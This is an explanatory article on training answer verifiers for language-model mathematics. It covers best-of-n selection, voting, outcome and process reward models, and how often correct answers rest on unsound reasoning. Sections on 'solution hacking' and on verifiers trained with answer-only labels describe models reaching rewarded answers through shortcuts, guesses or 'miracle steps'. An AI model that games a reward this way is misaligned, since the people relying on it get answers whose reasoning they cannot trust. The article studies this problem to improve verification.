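# Training answer verifiers on reasoning quality instead of final-answer correctness alone

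## Verifiers and best-of-n selection

A verifier is a model that scores candidate solutions to a problem so that a person or program can keep the best one. Researchers usually pair verifiers with large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can write a different solution each time it gets the same mathematics problem. Some of those solutions will be right and others wrong, and the verifier has to tell them apart without access to the correct answer.

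Training a verifier requires many labeled solutions. The easiest label to produce comes from comparing a solution's final answer with a reference answer, which a short program can do. This answer-only label ignores the rationale, meaning the written reasoning that leads to the answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through mistaken reasoning counts as a good example. Researchers have since tried several labels that judge the reasoning itself but take more work to produce. How much those labels can help depends on how selection works and where it uses the verifier's score.

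### Sampling, scoring and voting

Researchers call the language model that writes the candidates the generator. In best-of-n selection the generator writes n solutions $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a problem $x$, the verifier gives each one a score $r(x,y_i)$, and the system returns the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i)$$

A verifier can only select a correct answer if at least one of the n samples is correct. If each sample has probability $p$ of being right, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is the accuracy of a perfect verifier. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured this ceiling for a one-billion-parameter model on 512 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect verifier choosing among 32 samples would be right 77.2% of the time. If the model had the same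 20.9% chance on each problem, at least one of 32 samples would almost always be right. The remaining 23% are mostly problems that the model hardly ever solves.

Majority voting needs no verifier at all. It returns the final answer $a$ that the largest number of samples reach:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed voting over sampled answers, expecting different correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and mistakes to lead to different ones. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. On Hou's 512 problems, voting reached 45.5%, well above the accuracy of a single sample but far below the ceiling.

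Voting fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong, so a verifier is useful mainly on problems that the generator usually gets wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates GSM8K problems by whether most of the 32 sampled solutions were correct. On the 331 problems where most were correct, voting chose a correct answer 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a trained verifier. Where correct solutions were in the minority, voting succeeded 19.3% of the time, slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

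A compromise is to let every sample vote but to weight its vote by the verifier's score, as Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) did in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\; r(x, y_i)$$

The three rules can each pick a different answer. Suppose a model generates six samples. Three give the answer 12, with scores of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25; two give 15, with scores of 0.60 and 0.50; and one gives 20, with a score of 0.95. Majority voting returns 12. Weighted voting returns 15, whose scores add up to 1.10, compared with 0.90 for 12 and 0.95 for 20. Best-of-n returns 20.

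Li and colleagues compared the selection rules over 100 samples per problem, using a small verifier trained on answer-only labels from 1,000 questions. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, as the generator, voting scored 80.0% on GSM8K, the verifier alone 65.9% and weighted voting 82.3%. With the much weaker davinci, the verifier alone beat voting, 27.0% to 21.3%, and weighted voting was again best at 30.6%. A poor verifier used alone can therefore reject many correct answers from a good generator, and including the votes reduces this loss. Votes help less when the verifier is stronger. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three generators with an answer-only verifier and 256 samples per problem. Adding votes to the verifier's scores raised accuracy by 1.6 or 1.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and changed it by less than half a point in either direction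 on GSM8K.

### The GSM8K verifier

Much of this work goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K and trained a verifier on it. The dataset has about 8,500 problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with 1,000 set aside for testing.

They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training set's written solutions to serve as the generator. They stopped after two passes through the data because longer training made the samples too similar. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. Next they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelled each one correct or incorrect solely by its final answer. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, for one pass over these labelled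 solutions. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

The usual way to train such a verifier is to minimise the binary cross-entropy loss, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) set out in *Generative Verifiers*. For a solution with label $y$ (1 if the final answer matches the reference, 0 if it does not) and score $r$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

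$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\, y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r) \,\right]$$

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily: for a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when the answer is right and about 2.3 when it is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error $(r-y)^2$ by default and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference. This is unsurprising because, on average, both losses are lowest when $r$ equals the share of correct labels among the solutions that the verifier cannot distinguish. With either loss, the score estimates the chance that a solution like this one ends in the right answer.

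Their verifier made this prediction after every token, with the same target label each time. A version that predicted only at the end of the solution learned faster but soon overfitted. They suspected that predicting after every token encouraged the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorise final answers.

Verifiers produced large gains for the time. The largest generator, with 175 billion parameters, solved about 35% of the test problems after fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier of the same size. A 6-billion-parameter generator with its own verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI also gave problems from the dataset to a small group of children aged nine to twelve, who scored 60%. With too little training data, the verifiers gave no benefit.

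Cobbe and colleagues labeled solutions by final answer alone, and they acknowledged that some would "reach the correct final answer using flawed reasoning" and enter the training set as positives. The finished verifier still gave a low score to one such solution, among five hand-picked examples in their appendix. The score was an error by the answer-only label, but they thought it was correct. In another experiment, however, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the work thoroughly.

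### More samples can make selection worse

More samples never reduce accuracy if the verifier is perfect, but with the 6-billion-parameter verifier, Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise until n reached about 400 and then decline. They attributed the decline to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to turn up as more samples are drawn. Taking a majority vote on the final answer among the top-ranked solutions helped somewhat. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with around 30 out of 3,200.

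Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this reversal should happen. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, what matters is which group typically scores higher. With thousands, what matters is which group produces the more extreme high scores. Let the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of n draws from a bell curve sits roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above its mean. If right solutions score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, the top wrong score catches up with the top right score near

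$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the means divided by the gap between the standard deviations. When $d$ is 3.5, for instance, $n^*$ is about 460. Wrong solutions plausibly have a wider spread, since they range from gibberish to convincing near misses. The formula gives a rough crossover, not the exact peak.

Recent work on code shows the same curve. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among growing numbers of candidate programs. The true quality of its choices peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.104, while the verifier's scores for them kept rising. Choices made by running the programs kept improving, reaching 0.831 at n = 2,048.

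Even small error rates greatly reduce accuracy, because selection picks the solution with the highest score. Hou randomly reversed some verdicts of the perfect verifier described above. With 10% of verdicts reversed, accuracy from 32 samples dropped from 77.2% to 53.1%; with 30% reversed, it was 28.7%, below majority voting. Errors do the most harm on difficult problems. If only one of 32 solutions is right, a 10% error rate means that about three of the 31 wrong ones also pass. Giving a high score to a bad solution or step is called a false acceptance.

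### One label per solution or one per step

Verifiers are also called reward models, because their scores can serve as the reward when researchers train a generator by trial and error. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished two types. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, usually an answer-only label. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label for each step. The type depends on the labels, not the form of the output. The GSM8K verifier produced a score after every token but was still an ORM, because every token in a solution shared one label.

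An ORM's score for a whole solution is normally its prediction at the final token. A PRM produces a list of step scores, which someone has to reduce to a single number before the candidates can compete. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied them together, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Others take the minimum, on the view that a solution is as good as its worst step, or take the score of the last step alone. The choice can change the winner. Here are two three-step solutions:

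| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Solution B | 0.95, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.257 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ranking by the product or minimum of the step scores selects A. Ranking by the last step's score selects B, even though the PRM rated a middle step as probably wrong. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the step scores mean. Uesato and colleagues labelled each step by whether the solution was correct up to that point, so every step after the first mistake counted as incorrect. A PRM that had learned those labels well would rarely score a step 0.9 after scoring an earlier one 0.3, and its last score would already reflect the earlier steps. If each score instead rates one step in isolation, the last score doesn't reflect whether the middle steps are correct.

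Multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, while three steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.73, even though each step in the longer solution has a higher score. The effect may be small in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% on MATH problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, choosing among 1,860 samples per problem. Neither method has become standard. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some PRMs and the minimum for others, and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) links the best choice to how the step labels were made.

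### A right answer or a sound rationale

An engineer who uses best-of-n selection and can test the result directly may care only about getting the right answer, but a teacher who gives the solution to a student also needs the rationale to be sound. A rationale is sound if it contains no factual, logical or calculation error that matters to its conclusion.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated six a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Because 12 is right, an answer-only label would mark the whole solution as correct. Human raters found mistakes in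 3.4% to 19.8% of the right-answer solutions they checked, depending on how the system had been trained and how it selected its answers.

Two measures separate these aims. Answer accuracy is how often the verifier picks a solution with the right final answer, whatever its rationale. Rationale accuracy is how often it picks the solution with the sound rationale. Nearly all the percentages above are answer accuracy, because a program can compute it. Majority voting selects only a final answer. If the winning answer is 12, the vote gives no basis for choosing among the solutions that end in 12, so Uesato and colleagues drew one at random. With weighted voting, they returned the highest-scoring solution in the winning group, so the verifier's scoring of the rationale still affected which solution was returned.

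The aims of selecting correct answers and selecting sound reasoning overlap heavily, because sound reasoning almost always leads to the right answer unless the problem or reference answer is faulty. They conflict when every correct answer among the n candidates rests on bad reasoning. A verifier that judges only whether answers are correct selects one of these candidates, which counts as a success. A verifier that judged soundness perfectly would give all n candidates low scores, and if a benchmark required it to choose one, it might well choose a wrong answer. If the system were allowed to abstain, it would return no answer.

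## Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning

An unsound correct answer is a solution with a correct final answer but unsound reasoning. Many papers call it a false positive. Soundness depends on which errors matter to the conclusion, and researchers who count these solutions have used different standards. Their estimates range from under a tenth of correct answers to about half.

### Which errors matter

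Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pencils and 5 loose ones. A model misreads the number of loose pencils as 7, calculates 3 × 12 as 34, and adds the two to get 41, which is right because the mistakes cancel. Correcting only the multiplication gives 43, and correcting only the misreading gives 39, so each mistake affects the answer. This suggests testing any error by correcting it alone and checking whether the argument still leads to the same answer. If the model writes 34 but later changes it to 36, the final argument no longer uses the wrong number. The annotation plan in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) has annotators record such recoveries separately from the earliest invalid step.

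Skipped steps are harder to judge, since every written argument leaves something out. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct listed seven steps, including "derive a formula" and "simplify the formula", but never wrote a formula down. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

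Most omissions are smaller. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) require each step to follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. They score only the final response, so a step left out of it counts as missing even if the model worked it out in the longer reasoning that current models write first. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write as briefly as possible, its share of correct and complete solutions fell by 31.7 percentage points. The model was the same, so a skipped step doesn't always mean the model couldn't supply it.

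A lucky guess is unsound when the text gives no reason to prefer the answer to the alternatives, though trying out candidates is not a fault in itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to identify a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, as the problem required, and stopped. It did not calculate the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

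An unproved assumption can also turn out to be true. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, $f(x)=ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for every $x$ from 0 to 1, and the problem asks how large $|a|+|b|+|c|$ can be. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct assumed that the best choice has $f(0)=1$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(\tfrac12)=-1$. This gives $8x^2-8x+1$ and a total of 17. The model checked that this polynomial stays within the limits and declared 17 the maximum. The check shows that 17 is possible, but a polynomial with a smaller total would have passed it too. The missing proof is short:

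$$a = 2f(0)+2f(1)-4f(\tfrac12), \qquad b = 4f(\tfrac12)-3f(0)-f(1), \qquad c=f(0)$$

Each value of $f$ lies between −1 and 1, so $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most 8, $|c|$ is at most 1, and the total cannot exceed 17. The solution is unsound without this step, even though the assumption was correct.

Harmless slips cause the most disagreement. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that do not affect the final answer. Read literally, that would excuse every error in a solution with a right answer, so the annotators must have used a narrower idea of "minor". In their example of a calculation error, a model had to find the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$. It wrote 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. In their example of a conceptual error, a model had to find the last digit of a tower of twenty-four 24s, each the exponent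 of the one below, and wrote a tower of only four. Both towers end in 6. Wang and colleagues counted both solutions as unsound, yet both pass the correction test, because someone could fix the error and keep the rest of the argument unchanged. A stricter reader might answer that the models drew their conclusions from false statements, and that only luck kept the errors from changing the answers.

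These cases involve two requirements, which *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) has annotators judge in separate passes. They first check whether each step is sound. Later, they accept the steps as given and check whether the steps together establish the answer, with no missing premise and no alternative left open. The pencil solution fails the first check. Even if every statement in the thallium solution were true, it could still fail the second.

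### Soundness and faithfulness

Reasoning is sound if it supports the answer, and faithful if it actually produced the answer. A model that has memorised an answer may write a valid proof of it afterwards, which is sound but unfaithful. Reasoning can also be faithful but unsound, as when a model says it is guessing and then guesses. Ren and colleagues found one such model, which wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it.

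Readers can sometimes see where an answer came from. Asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, another model got stuck partway, recalled that the curve is a parabola, remarked "I've seen this" and added a two-line justification. A more polished response would have hidden the switch from derivation to recall. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a visible rationale as suggestive evidence, not proof, of how the model reached its answer, because a rationale can leave out whatever determined the answer.

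Annotation schemes do not always separate whether the reasoning is valid from whether the model chose its answer first. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels a response a lucky guess if the answer is right but the reasoning is invalid or irrelevant, and a post-hoc rationalisation if the model seems to have chosen the answer first and the reasoning does not support it. A good proof of a memorised answer would therefore not be labelled a post-hoc rationalisation.

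A verifier that reads only the solution can judge soundness. Testing faithfulness requires other evidence, such as an experiment that changes the written steps to see whether the answer changes. When choosing among finished solutions, soundness is what matters, since a valid proof is equally useful to its reader however the model found the answer. Faithfulness matters more for predicting from a rationale how the model will handle the next problem.

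### How many right answers guessing would produce

A simple model shows how common unsound correct answers should be if they come only from blind guessing. Suppose the generator solves a share $k$ of problems soundly and guesses the rest among $m$ equally likely answers. Its accuracy $A$, and the share $s$ of its right answers that are sound, are

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad s = \frac{k}{A} = \frac{k}{k+(1-k)/m}$$

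Accuracy is easy to measure, so the useful form is the one that recovers $k$ from it:

$$k = \frac{A - 1/m}{1-1/m}$$

On a yes/no task with 59% correct answers, $k$ is (0.59 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.18, so sound reasoning would account for 0.18/0.59, or about 31%, of the correct answers. More than two thirds of the examples labeled good based on the final answer alone would lack sound reasoning.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each depend on several facts, the measured share of correct answers with sound reasoning is even lower, at 19%. If accuracy there was also 59%, correct answers with sound reasoning made up only 11% of all solutions. The other 89% must then have been right (0.59 − 0.11)/0.89 = 54% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A model may get one fact right and another wrong, or favour whichever of "yes" and "no" is more often correct. It may also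 recall the answer but explain it badly, or the raters may have failed solutions over small errors. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

The correction for guessing also overrated two models from late 2025. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to say whether a proof was correct, a task where guessing scores 50%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98%, which gives a $k$ of 0.96, but its score fell to 76% when it also had to give a structured explanation of its verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 97%, for a $k$ of 0.94, and 82% with the explanation. Both models reached far more correct verdicts that they could not properly explain than blind guessing would produce.

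Human checkers have found that correct answers to competition mathematics problems come from unsound reasoning far more often than random guessing would explain. If a generator solves half of a set of AIME problems soundly and guesses the rest at random among 1,000 possible answers, 99.9% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning.

### What human checkers found

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 competition problems from MATH, 90 from the AIME and 100 from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Some experiments used best-of-n selection or weighted voting over whole solutions. Others used tree search, which builds solutions a step at a time and extends the partial solutions that a process reward model scores highly. Annotators then checked the selected solutions with correct answers for jumps in reasoning and for logical, calculation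 and conceptual errors. Wang and colleagues do not say who the annotators were or how often they agreed.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, both when unsound solutions counted as correct and when they did not, but the gap between the two measures persisted for every selection method. For the largest Qwen model, with 256 samples per problem, the share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning was higher on harder problem sets. Specialised training mattered more than size, and on the AIME the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model had a smaller share of such answers than the general-purpose 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which jumped to conclusions more often.

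Correct answers reached by unsound reasoning also inflate the ceiling on best-of-n accuracy. Even a model that guesses blindly at an AIME answer 256 times will hit the right one at least once with probability $1-0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. Wang and colleagues found a large gap between this ceiling and the accuracy of best-of-n, but the gap shrank when they excluded unsound solutions. A better verifier can therefore improve accuracy by less than the ceiling suggests, because some of the right answers it might pick come from unsound reasoning.

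*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter definition to stronger models, counting a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The researchers collected solutions to 146 problems with final answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for right answers. Mathematics graduate students with long experience of competitions annotated them with the official solutions at hand. Three different experts then reviewed each annotation in turn.

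| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right and sound | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, high-school olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 49.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but the counts make it the sound share.

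Blind guessing cannot account for these results. Of the 88 solutions without sound reasoning, 59 (67%) still had the right answer. Guessing between two options would be right only half the time, and olympiad problems usually have far more possible answers. The models were evidently getting close to the answer by methods that fell short of a proof. Guo and colleagues also sorted the flawed solutions in their full dataset, which includes proof problems, by main error. Logical fallacies made up 59.8% and guesses, which include generalising from a few cases without proof, made up 34.1%. Calculation mistakes, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities together made up the remaining 6% or so.

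*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a small Qwen3 model trained on outcomes. The paper lists six types of correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, including the "miracle step", in which a crucial result or the final answer appears with no intelligible connection to the earlier steps.

Other checkers found much lower rates of unsound reasoning behind correct answers for some models. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. In one part of the study, the judges saw only solutions that had correct final answers to 112 problems from recent competitions, and decided whether each was also a valid proof. When a valid proof was required, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost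 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had similar answer accuracy.

All these models are old. The Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models date from 2024 and do not produce the long reasoning now usual. The others came out in the first half of 2025.

### Newer models

Recent models still reach correct answers by unsound reasoning. In 2026, Petrov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 200 solutions to hard competition problems, drawn from a pool written mostly by models from late 2025 and 2026. Its judgement of the full proof matched a check of the final answer alone 73% of the time. A solution with a wrong answer can hardly be a correct proof, so nearly all of the remaining 27% must have right answers without adequate justification. The 27% is a share of all solutions, and the figure would be higher as a share of solutions with right answers.

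*IMProofBench* (2025) reports a gap in the same direction for research-level mathematics, where GPT-5.4 scored 75% on questions with a final answer and wrote complete solutions in an estimated 49% of cases. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so their difference does not measure how many correct answers came from unsound reasoning.

Ren and colleagues have the broadest recent data, with 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of three language models judged the solutions. Among right answers, the share reached by shortcuts was 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It was 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model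 included as a weak reference.

Some shortcuts are sound. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the primality tests and the multiplication are correct, the match proves the answer. A separate program that looked only for faulty steps found none in 14.7% of the hacked solutions it checked, but flagged 53.0% of the honest ones for local slips.

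Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. The judges flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often shortcuts led to correct answers.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the models could have given a proper derivation. They told three models to state their planned derivation first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if they could not solve the problem rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of solutions that were correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, but it should have risen if the models had been skipping derivations they could have written. It did rise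 on contest mathematics, from 51.9% to 56.2%, when a different instruction asked the models to show why no other answer was possible. On the hardest problems, models seem to take most shortcuts because they can't derive the answer.

### How much depends on strictness

Rates differ between studies partly because some judges are stricter than others. Ren and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and the same 300 solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%, so strictness alone can change a rate by a factor of about 1.8.

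A factor of that size could explain much of the difference between the 50% of right answers that Guo and colleagues found unsound and the loss of almost 30% that Dekoninck and colleagues measured for o3. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow, whereas the guidelines for the Open Proof Corpus specified which omissions were acceptable. Dividing 50% by 1.8 gives 28%, but the comparison is rough because the problems and models also differ.

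Long solutions are also less likely to meet a requirement that every step be sound, because they have more steps that could be wrong. In the annotations for *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, 90.0% of individual steps were sound but only 74.5% of whole solutions were.

The difficulty of the problems and the model's tendencies clearly affect how often right answers rest on unsound reasoning, as does the strictness of the graders. Guo and colleagues' annotators, applying the same rules throughout, found 42% of right answers unsound on OpenMathReasoning and 100% on the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the second figure rests on only 13 answers. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus applied one set of guidelines to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so strictness cannot explain the difference between those models. On the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, human raters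 found mistakes in at most 19.8% of the right-answer solutions they checked, even though the models that wrote them were much weaker.

Low rates are sensitive to plain mistakes by the judges. Two judges of the same proof in the Open Proof Corpus agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

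This gives a $p$ of about 5%. Judges with that error rate would reject about 5% of sound solutions, which could account for more than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8% loss but only a small part of o3's.

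## What a verifier learns from answer-only labels

The argument against answer-only labels is that some solutions reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, and these labels mark them as good. A verifier trained on the labels therefore learns not to penalize such solutions, and best-of-n selection then returns them. If this is right, a verifier can have excellent answer accuracy but poor rationale accuracy, and drawing more samples will not help.

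Human checkers have confirmed the first premise, though the rates they found vary widely. The StrategyQA figure comes from *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024). The researchers had Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, write solutions to the yes/no questions, and had GPT-4 judge each rationale against the facts supplied in the dataset. The model answered correctly 59% of the time, and GPT-4 accepted the rationale in 19% of those cases. The researchers also judged 100 of the rationales by hand, and their agreement with GPT-4 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

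Answer-only labels mark a solution as good whenever its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is unsound. On StrategyQA, 81% of the positive examples would be unsound. The labels can also mark sound steps as incorrect. If a solution has nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth that makes the answer wrong, a verifier trained to predict the outcome after every step gets the label "incorrect" for all ten.

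Best-of-n can return unsound solutions even when the verifier doesn't score them higher than sound ones. If the verifier gives equal scores to sound and unsound solutions that reach the same answer, the choice between them is random.

A verifier trained on answer-only labels may not learn to check reasoning. It can predict whether an answer is right by solving the problem itself, checking the reasoning, or relying on surface features such as length. Training favors whichever method best predicts the labels, and a verifier that checks the reasoning will be penalized for marking down many unsound solutions that reach the correct answer.

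### The ceiling for a verifier that accepts or rejects

Suppose first that the premise is true and the verifier simply accepts or rejects each candidate. A share $p$ of the candidates is sound. The verifier accepts every sound candidate and a share $a$ of the unsound ones, so it accepts any given candidate with probability

$$q = p + (1-p)\,a$$

The system picks at random among the accepted candidates and returns nothing if there are none. At least one of n candidates gets through with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, and an accepted candidate is sound with probability $p/q$. The chance of returning a sound solution is therefore

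$$S_n = \frac{p}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^n\right] \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a} \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one solution, but it doesn't change the share of accepted solutions that are sound. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several generators.

On StrategyQA, by the earlier calculation, $p$ is 0.11 and unsound solutions are right 54% of the time. A verifier that had learned the answer-only labels perfectly would accept every right answer, so $a$ is 0.54. The chance that its selected solution is sound therefore has a ceiling of 0.11/0.59, or 19%. One sample gives 11%, two give about 16%, and five come within half a point of the ceiling. If every question were equally hard, a perfect judge of soundness would reach about 44% with five samples and would keep improving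 with more. The answer-only verifier cannot exceed 19%, even though it selects a right answer whenever at least one candidate has one.

The ceiling is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. If GPT-4 was too strict and the true share was 30%, the ceiling would be 30%. To raise it much further, the verifier must accept very few unsound candidates, because they outnumber sound ones eight to one. For 90% of the selected solutions to be sound, the verifier could accept no more than 1.4% of the unsound candidates.

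Rejecting sound solutions does less harm. If the verifier rejects a share $b$ of them, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}$$

With no false acceptances ($a=0$), the ceiling equals 1 for any $b$ below 1, so false rejections only mean that the system needs more samples. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast between the two kinds of error, but the contrast is exact only when one of them is absent. On StrategyQA, a verifier that accepted 54% of unsound solutions would have its ceiling fall from 19% to about 10% if it also rejected half the sound ones.

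The ratio that matters is $a/(1-b)$, the acceptance rate for bad candidates divided by the rate for good ones, which explains why asking several judges does not always help. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, counting a candidate as bad if its final answer was wrong. Going from one verdict to the majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio rose slightly. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts improved the final choice among 64 samples by 4.8 points.

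### When scores are graded

With graded scores, the ceiling no longer depends on the sound share among all accepted candidates. As n grows, the winning score moves toward the top of the range, so what matters is the sound share there. If sound solutions have score density $g_s$ and unsound ones $g_u$, the chance that a solution with score $r$ is sound is

$$\eta(r) = \frac{p\,g_s(r)}{p\,g_s(r)+(1-p)\,g_u(r)}$$

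Iyengar proves that success tends to the value that $\eta$ approaches at the top of the range, provided that it approaches one. This value can be higher or lower than the accept-or-reject ceiling. Suppose that 1,000 typical candidates fall into three score bands:

| Score band | Sound | Unsound | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |
| High | 88 | 102 | 46% |
| Highest | 2 | 8 | 20% |

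A single sample is sound 11% of the time. With ten samples, the best score usually falls in the high band, and the selected solution is sound 39% of the time. With 100 samples, this drops to 30% because the selected solution now usually comes from the highest band, and with 1,000 it drops to 20%. The verifier separates most sound solutions from most unsound ones, but as the number of samples grows, it is more likely to select one of the few unsound solutions that it scores highest.

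The GSM8K verifier's accuracy fell at large n for the same reason, but its training at least penalized wrong answers. Answer-only labels mark an unsound solution as correct when its final answer is right, so if such solutions get the highest scores, further training on the same labels provides no signal to lower those scores.

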